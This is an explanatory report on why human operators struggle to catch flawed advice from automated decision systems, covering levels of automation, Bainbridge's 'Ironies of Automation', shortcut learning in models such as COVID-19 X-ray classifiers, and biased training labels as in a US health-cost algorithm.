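# Spurious and biased solutions from opaque automation, and why human operators struggle to correct them

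## How people supervise automated decisions, and what can go wrong

Automated decision systems are computer programs that work out what to do in a particular case, such as which way to turn an aircraft, how to steer power around an overloaded line, which diagnosis fits a scan, or which job applicants to interview. Organisations that use them for serious decisions often keep a person in charge, called the operator, who supervises the system during use and has to step in when it is wrong. Operators include air traffic controllers, doctors who read scans with a suggested diagnosis beside them, and caseworkers who receive lists of welfare claims that a program has flagged as suspicious.

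A solution, in this report, is any output about what to do, from a turn for an aircraft to a ranking of applicants. If the system shows its solution to the operator for approval instead of carrying it out at once, the solution is an advisory. The operator watches the situation, judges what the system proposes, and then accepts it, changes it or replaces it. Outsiders tend to forget the need for a replacement. A controller who rejects an advisory still has two aircraft heading for each other and soon needs another plan. An intervention is any act by which a person stops, changes or replaces a solution, or has the system itself corrected.

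Human supervision protects people only if the operator can tell a bad solution from a good one in time to act. That is doubtful when the solution rests on an accidental pattern or biased data, nothing on the screen shows this, and the solution is unlike any the operator would have thought of.

### Degrees of automation

The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) divides a task into three parts: gathering and combining information, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. Carrying out the choice is either manual or automatic, but choosing has many levels of automation, which the Council's panel ranked by how tightly the system constrains the operator's options.

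At low levels of automation, the system offers the operator several solutions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, the first AI-based decision aid in the control room of a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It presents a range of options with evidence for and against them, and the engineer chooses. Even a list limits the engineer's choice a little, since an engineer in a hurry may have no time to look for an option that is missing from it. A more automated system shows one solution and waits for consent. At a higher level still, a system may announce its solution and carry it out after a set delay unless the operator objects. At the highest level, it acts without consent, and the operator learns of the action afterwards or not at all.

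The effect of an operator doing nothing changes somewhere along this range. If the operator is distracted or undecided, a system that requires consent does not carry out its solution, but a system that proceeds unless the operator objects will carry it out.

The Council's panel recommended a high level of automated decision-making for tasks with little uncertainty and risk. For riskier tasks, it wanted systems to do no more than suggest one preferred solution. It advised that the operator then carry out the solution by hand or by voice, because this encourages a review of the system's recommendation. The advice is sensible, but it relies on the assumption that a review would reveal the fault.

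### Two aircraft, and a third

An invented case, which later sections also use, challenges that assumption. Two aircraft, A and B, are converging at 35,000 feet and will meet in about ten minutes. The controller has to keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports this minimum from the basic course for British trainee controllers. Most controllers would turn one of the two aircraft or change its level, but the system advises slowing a third aircraft, C, by 30 knots. C is 80 nautical miles away at 36,000 feet, and the controller had not linked it to the conflict.

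In one version of the story, this plan is better than any a person would have made. The crew of A has already asked to climb to 36,000 feet, and the only obstacle is C, which would cross A's path too closely at that level. If C flies 30 knots slower, it will be 5 nautical miles further back after ten minutes, and A can climb. B then passes underneath A, and no aircraft has to take a detour.

In the other version, the advisory is based on a traffic pattern that ended last month. The system learned from records in which controllers often slowed flights on C's route during the busy arrival hours. During those hours, a local procedure also sent flights like B down to a lower level early. This descent removed the conflicts, and slowing the flights on C's route only happened at the same time. The authorities have since withdrawn the procedure, so B will now stay at 35,000 feet. If the controller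 slows C and waits, A and B will keep converging.

On the screen the two versions look alike: an instruction for C, and a note that the conflict between A and B is resolved.

A well-trained controller does have grounds for suspicion. Carvell and colleagues describe the method that British trainees learn as one that tries to keep aircraft safely apart even if the controller issues no further instruction. Slowing C fails that test in both versions, because A and B stay on course for each other until one of them changes level. The test therefore gives the controller a reason to refuse the good advisory as well as the bad one. Refusing adds a turn and a few extra miles, whereas accepting the bad advisory uses up minutes that the controller needs. That difference may favor refusing, but a controller who refuses everything odd gets no benefit from the system in exactly the cases where it does better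 than people, and in crowded airspace the ordinary turn may lead straight into other traffic.

### Air traffic control in 2026

No controller faces this choice in routine work yet. Researchers have tried to automate controllers' decisions for more than fifty years, but in January 2026 Carvell and colleagues found no system in operation that does so. Current tools flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do. ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, comes closest to being an exception. It relies on hand-made rules of thumb and is not yet in service.

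Trials have gone further. Carvell and colleagues, who work at the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, put two prototype agents through a simulated version of the trainee course. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. Falcon starts with a rough plan for each aircraft and repeatedly varies it, keeping what is safer and more efficient. In each assessment, an instructor watches three half-hour simulations and grades the agent like a human trainee, although the simulator's software handles radio communication. Neither agent bases its decisions on patterns in old traffic records, so neither would make the mistake in the invented case by learning it from them. At airports, Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* described tests at Heathrow and Singapore Changi of Aimee, a system that follows aircraft on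 camera and alerts the controller to possible conflicts, again leaving the decision to a person.

On 21 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using a system called SMART around Washington to help plan traffic before aircraft reach a controller's screen. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reported that it combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours or days ahead. The FAA's pre-launch fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes it as a planning layer alongside the existing systems, with controllers still responsible for separating aircraft.

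On 15 September, US transportation secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Eight weeks later, the SMART system covered all 22 US centers that handle traffic between airports. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington study the system's data and send scheduling recommendations to a command center in Virginia. The center forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to follow them. By the FAA's count, the system had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, and the figures do not show how many recommendations staff rejected or why.

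It is disputed whether the staff are in a position to reject anything. In a 9 October letter, Rep. Ocasio-Cortez and other lawmakers relayed accounts that frontline workers had heard of the rollout only days ahead or not at all, and had no time to learn how the system works (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they still had no substantive evidence of proper validation before the national expansion. They also raised a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, which the FAA attributes to a telecommunications failure. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor, saying that it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

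So AI advice on routes and schedules is in daily use across the United States, while automated decisions about keeping aircraft apart are still in research and trials. This affects the risk, because a manager with hours to spare can question a recommendation, telephone somebody, or wait for a newer forecast, while the controller with A and B on the screen has a few minutes. Leyli-abadi and colleagues likewise note that planning up to a week ahead leaves people ample time for review. But the manager needs more than time to find out which of 200 data streams a recommendation depends on.

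### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Much of this difficulty predates machine learning. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which operator error played a part, managers and regulators called for removing people from such systems altogether. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge responded in 1983 with her paper "Ironies of Automation". Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, explains her argument and describes what became of it.

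Bainbridge argued that designers cannot foresee everything, so when they automate a plant, the operator is left with the tasks nobody thought of automating and the failures nobody anticipated. These are the hardest parts of the job, and the operator is out of practice, because the machine now does the routine work through which people used to build and maintain their skill. In Bainbridge's words, "a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one". Such an operator also knows less about the plant's current state and the automation's logic, and has to act quickly on little information. Constant watching does not help much, since people get worse at visual monitoring after about half an hour. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to make sure the alarm works.

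Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, a human has no obvious standard by which to approve or reject them. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. This seems only partly right for the advisory about C, because checking a plan can be much easier than finding it. A controller who would never have thought of slowing C might confirm the plan in seconds on learning that C blocks A's climb. If the advisory arrives without that information, checking it becomes impossible, or nearly so.

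Bainbridge's argument has held up well. Strauch, formerly of the US National Transportation Safety Board, concluded that the problems were still unresolved after more than three decades and linked them to later accidents, including one in aviation where a lack of manual practice played a role. He also counted some 1,800 works that cite her paper, but that shows its influence, not its accuracy. An experiment by Wickens and Kessel, from before her paper, is better evidence. People who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic one. In 1998, the National Research Council's panel similarly warned that continued automation eventually puts manual skills at risk and slows people's reactions in emergencies. It wanted designers to ensure that recovery never depends on skills likely to fade.

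Bainbridge proposed regular periods of manual control, simulator training, better alarms and, where it is safe, automatic shutdown. She conceded that training cannot cover faults that nobody has anticipated. Shutdown is also more practical for a chemical plant than for air traffic. Her argument concerns what happens when a system fails, and she did not try to show that automation causes more accidents overall. A system that rarely fails may still cause fewer accidents than a skilled person working alone, even if its operator is out of practice.

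### The risk as an argument

The failures Bainbridge had in mind often make themselves known: a pump stops, a reading jumps, an alarm sounds. A trained system, meaning one that derives its decision rule from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote, can go wrong while everything appears to work. In the second version of the story about C nothing has broken down. The risk can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

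1. Trained systems can rest their solutions on the wrong feature of a case, or on biased data.
2. The operator cannot see this in the time available.
3. The solution may lie outside what the operator considers, which leaves the operator without a plan of their own to compare it with.
4. Stepping in requires detection, judgement, time and power, and the lack of any one of them can prevent it.

Conclusion: a person who is formally in charge of an automated system may be unable to correct it.

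The following sections test these premises, which are not equally important, against examples and experiments. Where operators can readily find out what a solution depends on, the second premise is false, and the problem described in the first does much less harm. The third is not strictly necessary. A wrong solution that looks ordinary can also get past operators, perhaps more easily, because it gives them no reason to look again. When a solution is unfamiliar, though, operators lose their quickest check, which is to ask whether they would have done the same. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines were hesitant about an AI planning aid, and in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) a manager there recalled having to convince them that it would not "run rogue and make weird decisions". They were persuaded fairly quickly, which could mean that they learned to judge the odd proposals,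 or only that they stopped worrying about them.

The National Research Council's panel said the safety consequences of a failure depend on how far the time available exceeds the time people need to recover. Detecting a problem does not guarantee enough time to correct it. Before the collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people, controllers saw warnings at least 20 seconds ahead and tried to alert both aircraft, according to Scientific American. They could not prevent the crash, though the account involves no AI advisory. People can also have enough time but lack the power to change a decision. Under SMART, a local manager decides whether to adopt a new route, and the controller, who has to keep the aircraft apart, works with the resulting traffic.

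## Spurious correlations: solutions that rest on the wrong feature

In the bad version of the aircraft C story, the system relied on a link between slower flights and resolved conflicts that appeared in its records only because of the early-descent procedure.

Such a link is a spurious correlation. Let Y be the outcome (the conflict disappears), C its cause (the early descent), and S an incidental feature that tends to occur alongside C (the slower flights). The correlation between S and Y is spurious if P(Y | C), the probability of Y given C, stays the same from one setting to another while P(Y | S) does not. A setting can be a hospital, a make of camera, a season or a set of traffic procedures. An early descent separates A and B whatever the procedure, but slower flights go together with resolved conflicts only while the procedure is in force.

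Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the settings in which people will use the system. If the procedure had stayed in force forever, the advice to slow C would have been pointless but harmless.

A shortcut is a decision rule that a trained system has based on a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. Its examples include image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them and miss a cow on a beach.

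A correlation in the data may not be spurious, and a system may not use it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) begins with a very broad definition that covers any attribute A whose presence changes the probability of a label in the training data, so that P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). By that definition, words of praise in a film review are suspect because they make the label "positive" more likely, even though praise is what the label is supposed to record. *UNMASK* therefore adds a second step, which edits the attribute out of a text while keeping the meaning and checks whether the model's answer changes.

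### Similar-looking problems

Random errors fall on all kinds of cases, and repeating the process often corrects them. For example, if a garbled message gives the wrong status for a piece of airspace, a second message will often correct it. A shortcut goes wrong on the same kind of case every time, and running the system again produces the same wrong solution. Shortcuts also differ from biased training data, in which the records themselves misstate the truth or people's needs, because a spurious correlation can arise from records that contain no errors.

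A spurious correlation can be hard to distinguish from a true but indirect indicator. A falling barometer does not cause a storm, but sailors in any port can rely on it because the drop in air pressure it measures also comes with the storm. Some cases are in between. In an account by the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), the researcher Alex DeGrave imagines a system that infers from a chest X-ray that the patient is elderly and therefore more likely to have COVID-19. DeGrave calls this "not wrong per se", but a doctor would expect the finding to come from signs of disease in the lungs. Age is a usable indicator only if older people also have more infections at the next hospital that uses the system.

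### A military area and a timetable

Suppose a route runs past a military training area. The correct turn is north around the area when it is active, and south through it when it is inactive, which saves fuel. A new system can use two features to choose the turn. One is a reading of the area's status, which is right 90% of the time because some messages arrive late. The other is the hour of day, which matches the correct turn in 95% of the training records because the air force has been flying to a fixed timetable.

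Training adjusts a system to minimise its errors on the training records. Over 10,000 records, a rule based on the status reading makes 1,000 errors and a rule based on the hour makes 500, so training favours the hour.

Combining the two features does not help. Suppose that each turn is correct equally often and that the two features err independently. They then disagree in 14% of the records, with the hour right in 9.5% and the reading right in 4.5%. The rule with the fewest errors follows the hour in every disagreement, so the reading never changes the solution.

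The engineers test the system on 1,000 records they had kept back from the same months, and it gets about 950 right. That figure is correct for the old timetable. Then the air force changes its hours, and the hour of day matches the correct turn only half the time, so about 500 of the next 1,000 solutions are wrong. Some of those send aircraft into active military airspace. A system that used the status reading would have scored lower in the test, at 90%, but would have stayed at 90% after the change.

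### Why training settles on such features

The model uses the hour in this example because it is the better predictor on the records. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure, meaning that the most accurate model for the training data has to use the spurious feature. The paper cites a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink indicated their judgment, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph. In practice, the program would help make that diagnosis before there was any ink.

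Training often ends up with a spurious feature even when a sound one would do just as well. One reason is that training changes the model in small steps, each in a direction that reduces its errors. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), drawing on earlier work, reports that simple computations dominate these steps. Once a simple feature has removed most of the errors, few remain to push the model towards a more complicated one.

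Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by at least three features: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and position. A person would use shape, but the network used position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. The network's design also mattered, since a convolutional network, the usual type for images, could not have taken this shortcut.

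If several rules fit the data equally well, the data do not determine which one the system learns. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source.

One of their illustrations is a standard epidemic model. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 per day with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. Both fit the early data perfectly, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. The forecast depends on where the fitting procedure happened to start.

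The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a common image classifier, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the random parts of training. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

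They also tested BERT, an early language model from Google, on judging how similar two sentences are. The copies scored between 0.87 and 0.90. To measure reliance on gender stereotypes, they correlated each copy's associations between professions and gender with the real share of women in those jobs. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so copies with nearly the same score relied on gender to very different degrees.

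An ordinary test cannot reveal that a model relies on the wrong feature, because the test records come from the same source as the training records and contain the same coincidences. In Geirhos and colleagues' ordinary test pictures, the stars were in the same corners as in the training pictures. To find out which rule the model learned, a tester needs cases in which the features don't occur together, and choosing those cases requires some idea of which features to separate.

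### Asthma and pneumonia

In a well-known medical case from the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

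Another system in the project learned readable if-then rules, including one that gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that treatment, their risk is much higher.

Unlike in the timetable example, where the setting changed for outside reasons, here the system's own advice would have changed it. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home, removing the treatment that made the rule true.

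The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they rejected them because they could not find out what other such patterns the networks contained. They used logistic regression instead, despite its lower accuracy. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the pattern and correct it by changing a single number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a more accurate model that people can still read. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect the reason is again that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen nobody had measured. Doctors seem not to order this test for people who look healthy, so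 a missing result suggests that a doctor thought the patient looked well. The model would lose that information in a hospital that tested everybody.

The case is good evidence that accurate models learn such patterns from real hospital records, but not that they cause harm, because the researchers never used the networks in patient care. The researchers inferred that the networks had learned the asthma rule because a less accurate method had found the same pattern. That inference seems safe, although they did not inspect the networks to confirm it.

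### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

During the first year of the pandemic, researchers built thousands of AI systems to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical model to see what it had learned. As with several of the published models, they trained it on two separate collections. The 408 X-rays of infected patients came from journal figures and websites, while the more than 112,000 X-rays of uninfected patients came from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore correlated perfectly with the diagnosis.

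The model did well on new images from the same collections, but its predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish images, which they had expected to be safer because infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. These models also did well on images from their own source and poorly on the others, and simpler models did no better.

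Many of the Spanish patients had tested positive in a laboratory, and the gap might have arisen simply because their lungs looked normal. To rule this out, the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap remained.

To find out what the model used, the researchers mapped the parts of each image that most influenced its answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted image corners, arrows and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. When the researchers swapped these markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the model's odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose about a million-fold (by 13.85 in log odds). Only a handful of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised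 the odds sharply, because infected patients tended to appear in that position.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the drop in performance alone because it changes one feature and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. It also shows that a test at another hospital may not be enough, because the model still relied on patient position in the Spanish images, where this could still produce some correct answers. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the model's performance came from real signs of the disease.

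Few if any patients were affected. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The data could also be improved. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast could be used to predict the diagnosis in a collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts.

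### Larger models and more data

Larger models and better data seem to reduce this problem without removing it. A model trained on images of cows on beaches, in barns and on lorries is less likely to rely on grass. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their experiment with a larger image model that had first been trained on a far bigger collection of images. Its average accuracy on the pixelated images was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for the smaller model. But copies of the larger model still differed much more on some of the altered images than on the ordinary test.

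In the timetable example, ten times as many records from the old timetable would not help, because the hour would still be right in 95% of them and the status reading in 90%. Suppose instead that a share x of the records comes from a period in which the hour is right only half the time. The hour's overall accuracy is then 0.95 − 0.45x. Once x exceeds one ninth, or about 11%, this falls below 0.90 and training would favor the status reading. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argue that very large datasets still contain systematic coincidences, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that additional data do not necessarily cure shortcuts in X-ray models.

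Ravuru and Srivastava tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. RoBERTa is the later model and had stronger initial training. They found ten superficial cues in the training data, such as negative words in sentences labelled as contradictions. BERT relied on nine of these cues, and RoBERTa still relied on six. On a test that penalises one common shortcut, word overlap between the two sentences, RoBERTa scored about 74% and BERT about 52%.

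The improvement did not carry over to a second task, recognising toxic comments. The researchers grouped comments by the identity mentioned and by whether the comment was toxic, then measured each model's accuracy on the group it handled worst. RoBERTa got 56% and BERT 59%. Better initial training had weakened the shortcuts based on wording, but it did not stop the model from associating the mention of certain identities with toxicity.

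Models that combine images and language also rely on spurious cues. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five such models could tell if a given object was in a picture, comparing pictures with and without things that often appear alongside it. On a large collection of everyday scenes, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88% of the time when these cues were present and 68% when they were missing. The rate for Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model from February 2026, fell from 97% to 86%. The cues also led the models to report objects that were absent. Qwen3.5-9B's false detection rate was 0.3% without the cues and 6.8% with them.

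Hosseini and colleagues tried several instructions on three of the models, including a warning about the cue that misled them most, but none substantially reduced the gap.

These figures probably overstate the typical effect. For each kind of object, Hosseini and colleagues reported the cue with the largest effect out of as many as 32 candidates. They also compared different photographs, and an object in an unusual place may be harder to see for other reasons, such as its size or the lighting. Ravuru and Srivastava similarly object that the comparison measures correlation, not the cue's causal effect. The false detections are harder to explain away, since a model should not report a fire hydrant in a street scene that has none.

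Neither study shows how far the strongest systems of late 2026 depend on such cues, because BERT and RoBERTa are old and the models in *SpurLens* are small by current standards. Researchers still find shortcuts in newer work, however. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, treat them as a current problem for large language models. They also prove that the best correction depends on the training data, so in general nobody can work it out from the finished model and unlabelled new cases alone. An organisation that buys a model without access to its training data is in roughly that position. In medicine, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that an AI agent identified shortcuts in chest X-ray classification and that the researchers then corrected them.

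The size of a general model may also matter less than the objection implies. Organisations often adapt such a model to their work by training it further on their own records, which is called fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that spurious correlations can enter at this step. Even if a model was first trained on most of the internet, the control centre records used to fine-tune it may contain only one air force timetable.

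### Why an operator cannot guess the feature

Operators know their field, so they could list in advance the features a system might wrongly rely on. An air traffic controller, for example, would think of the hour, the weekday, the season and the runway in use. Hosseini and colleagues found their candidates in a similar way, by asking GPT-4 what commonly appears in pictures of an object, and many of its suggestions turned out to matter.

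But a list of candidates does not show which one the system uses. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained one sound classifier on applause that always came with laughter, another on birdsong with wind, and three more on similar pairs. Although they had planted these correlations themselves, they needed a test to find out which ones the classifiers used. Four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut. The worst affected was the one for running water and other liquids, whose score fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the women's voices from its training clips were missing. The fifth classifier was trained on dogs together with clocks, and it did just as well without the clocks.

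The strength of a correlation also doesn't reliably predict whether a model will use it. In the sentence task, one combination of words multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. Because of underspecification, the correlations a system uses may even change when engineers retrain it on the same data, so an operator who has learned the old version's weaknesses would have to start again.

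There are other features that nobody would think to list. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) point out in *ShortcutProbe* that a model may rely on particular pixels, which are hard to describe in words. Often the cue comes from how somebody collected the records, which knowledge of the job does not cover. A radiologist knows what an infected lung looks like, but has no reason to know that the pictures of infected lungs came from journal figures with arrows on them. Geirhos and colleagues tell an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The experimenters knew a great deal about vision, but the rats were using the smell of the paint.

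Watching the system work helps less than one might expect, because a shortcut produces many correct solutions. Even after the timetable change, the hour of day gives the correct turn half the time, and a correct turn looks the same whichever feature produced it. Joseph Janizek, DeGrave's co-author, said of the X-ray models that "problems only become clear once you look at many images," but a controller sees one conflict at a time.

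The pneumonia researchers were better placed than most operators to find spurious patterns. In the 1990s they already knew about the asthma rule, suspected there were others like it, and had no patient waiting for an answer. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later abstract about the project, they believe the original neural network had also learned to treat chest pain and heart disease as signs of low risk. But they noticed those patterns only when the newer, readable model displayed them.

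## Biased training data: errors that no single case reveals

The tests that exposed shortcuts all required researchers to know the right answers. For example, those who tested chest X-ray models on Spanish images knew which patients had COVID-19. If the recorded answers are wrong, a system can pass such tests and still treat people badly.

Training data are biased if the labels (the recorded answers that a system learns to predict), the selection of cases or the recorded decisions systematically misstate the truth, or people's needs, for some group or kind of case. A clerk who mistypes one date in a hundred, at the same rate for everyone, adds errors to the data but does not bias them.

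### Wrong labels, copied decisions and missing cases

Developers often want to predict something that nobody has recorded, such as illness or crime, so they train the system on a substitute. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) calls the resulting error "measurement bias". Its examples are arrests as a substitute for crimes and painkiller prescriptions as a substitute for pain. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, they will probably make more arrests there for the same amount of crime, and a system trained on arrests will rate that district's residents as more dangerous. Faulty instruments have a similar effect. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood through the skin, vary in accuracy between racial groups.

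A system can also copy people's past decisions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, point out that hiring algorithms predict employers' decisions or supervisors' ratings, and that racial and gender biases affect both. Air traffic records could be biased too. Suppose that for years controllers have sent one small airline's flights on longer routes because its pilots rarely complain. A system trained to reproduce their choices will do the same. Its solutions will look normal to the controllers, who would have chosen them too.

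Finally, the training data may lack some kinds of cases. The Dutch probation service uses a program called OXREC, which estimates a person's risk of reoffending from 13 characteristics. Its developers at Oxford University built it on records of people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch service also applies it to suspects and to convicted people who are not in prison. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026), in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), reports that the program's AUC was 0.75 on the Swedish prisoners and 0.68 on Dutch probation clients. The developers then lowered everybody's score in the same way, which left the relative weights of the characteristics unchanged. The missing cases may not explain the whole decline, because the Dutch service also defined 11 of the 13 characteristics differently.

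### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

A shortcut fails when the setting changes, but a system trained on a biased label may never fail this way. For example, the operator may care about illness, while the records contain medical costs. The system can predict costs accurately in every hospital and every year, even if costs are consistently a biased measure of illness for one group of patients.

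Testing on held-out records doesn't reveal the bias, because those records also contain Y*. Testing at another hospital exposed some of the X-ray shortcuts, but it won't reveal this bias if patients there face the same obstacles to care. To detect it, the tester needs a separate measurement of Y.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that unrepresentative data can create spurious correlations between a sensitive characteristic and other characteristics that matter for the task. If the only older applicants in a company's records happened to apply for jobs they were unqualified for, a hiring system could learn that age predicts failure.

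### Medical costs as a substitute for illness

Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to the inputs and scores of a commercial algorithm, and to the label its makers had chosen. US health systems use such tools to find patients for care programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

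The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. This target was reasonable because the programme was partly meant to save money, and it was standard in the industry.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill. If R is the score and E[Y | R] the average health of patients with that score, an unbiased algorithm should satisfy

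E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

When the researchers compared costs instead of health, Black and White patients with the same scores were similar. In the top 5% of scores, for example, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, by $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An algorithm that predicted costs correctly therefore had to underestimate illness in Black patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier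 research on other obstacles to care, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5% in the simulation, though no retrained algorithm achieved this increase.

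The researchers also trained three new algorithms on the same data, changing only the label. The table shows the patients each one put in the top 3%.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

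Training the model to predict illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it identified. The model identified somewhat fewer high-cost patients and more sick ones.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

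This is strong evidence because the researchers found the gap with several measures of health, identified its cause, and greatly reduced it by changing that cause. The count of chronic conditions comes from medical records, which also depend on access to care, so if doctors diagnose fewer of Black patients' illnesses, the true gap is larger than the study found.

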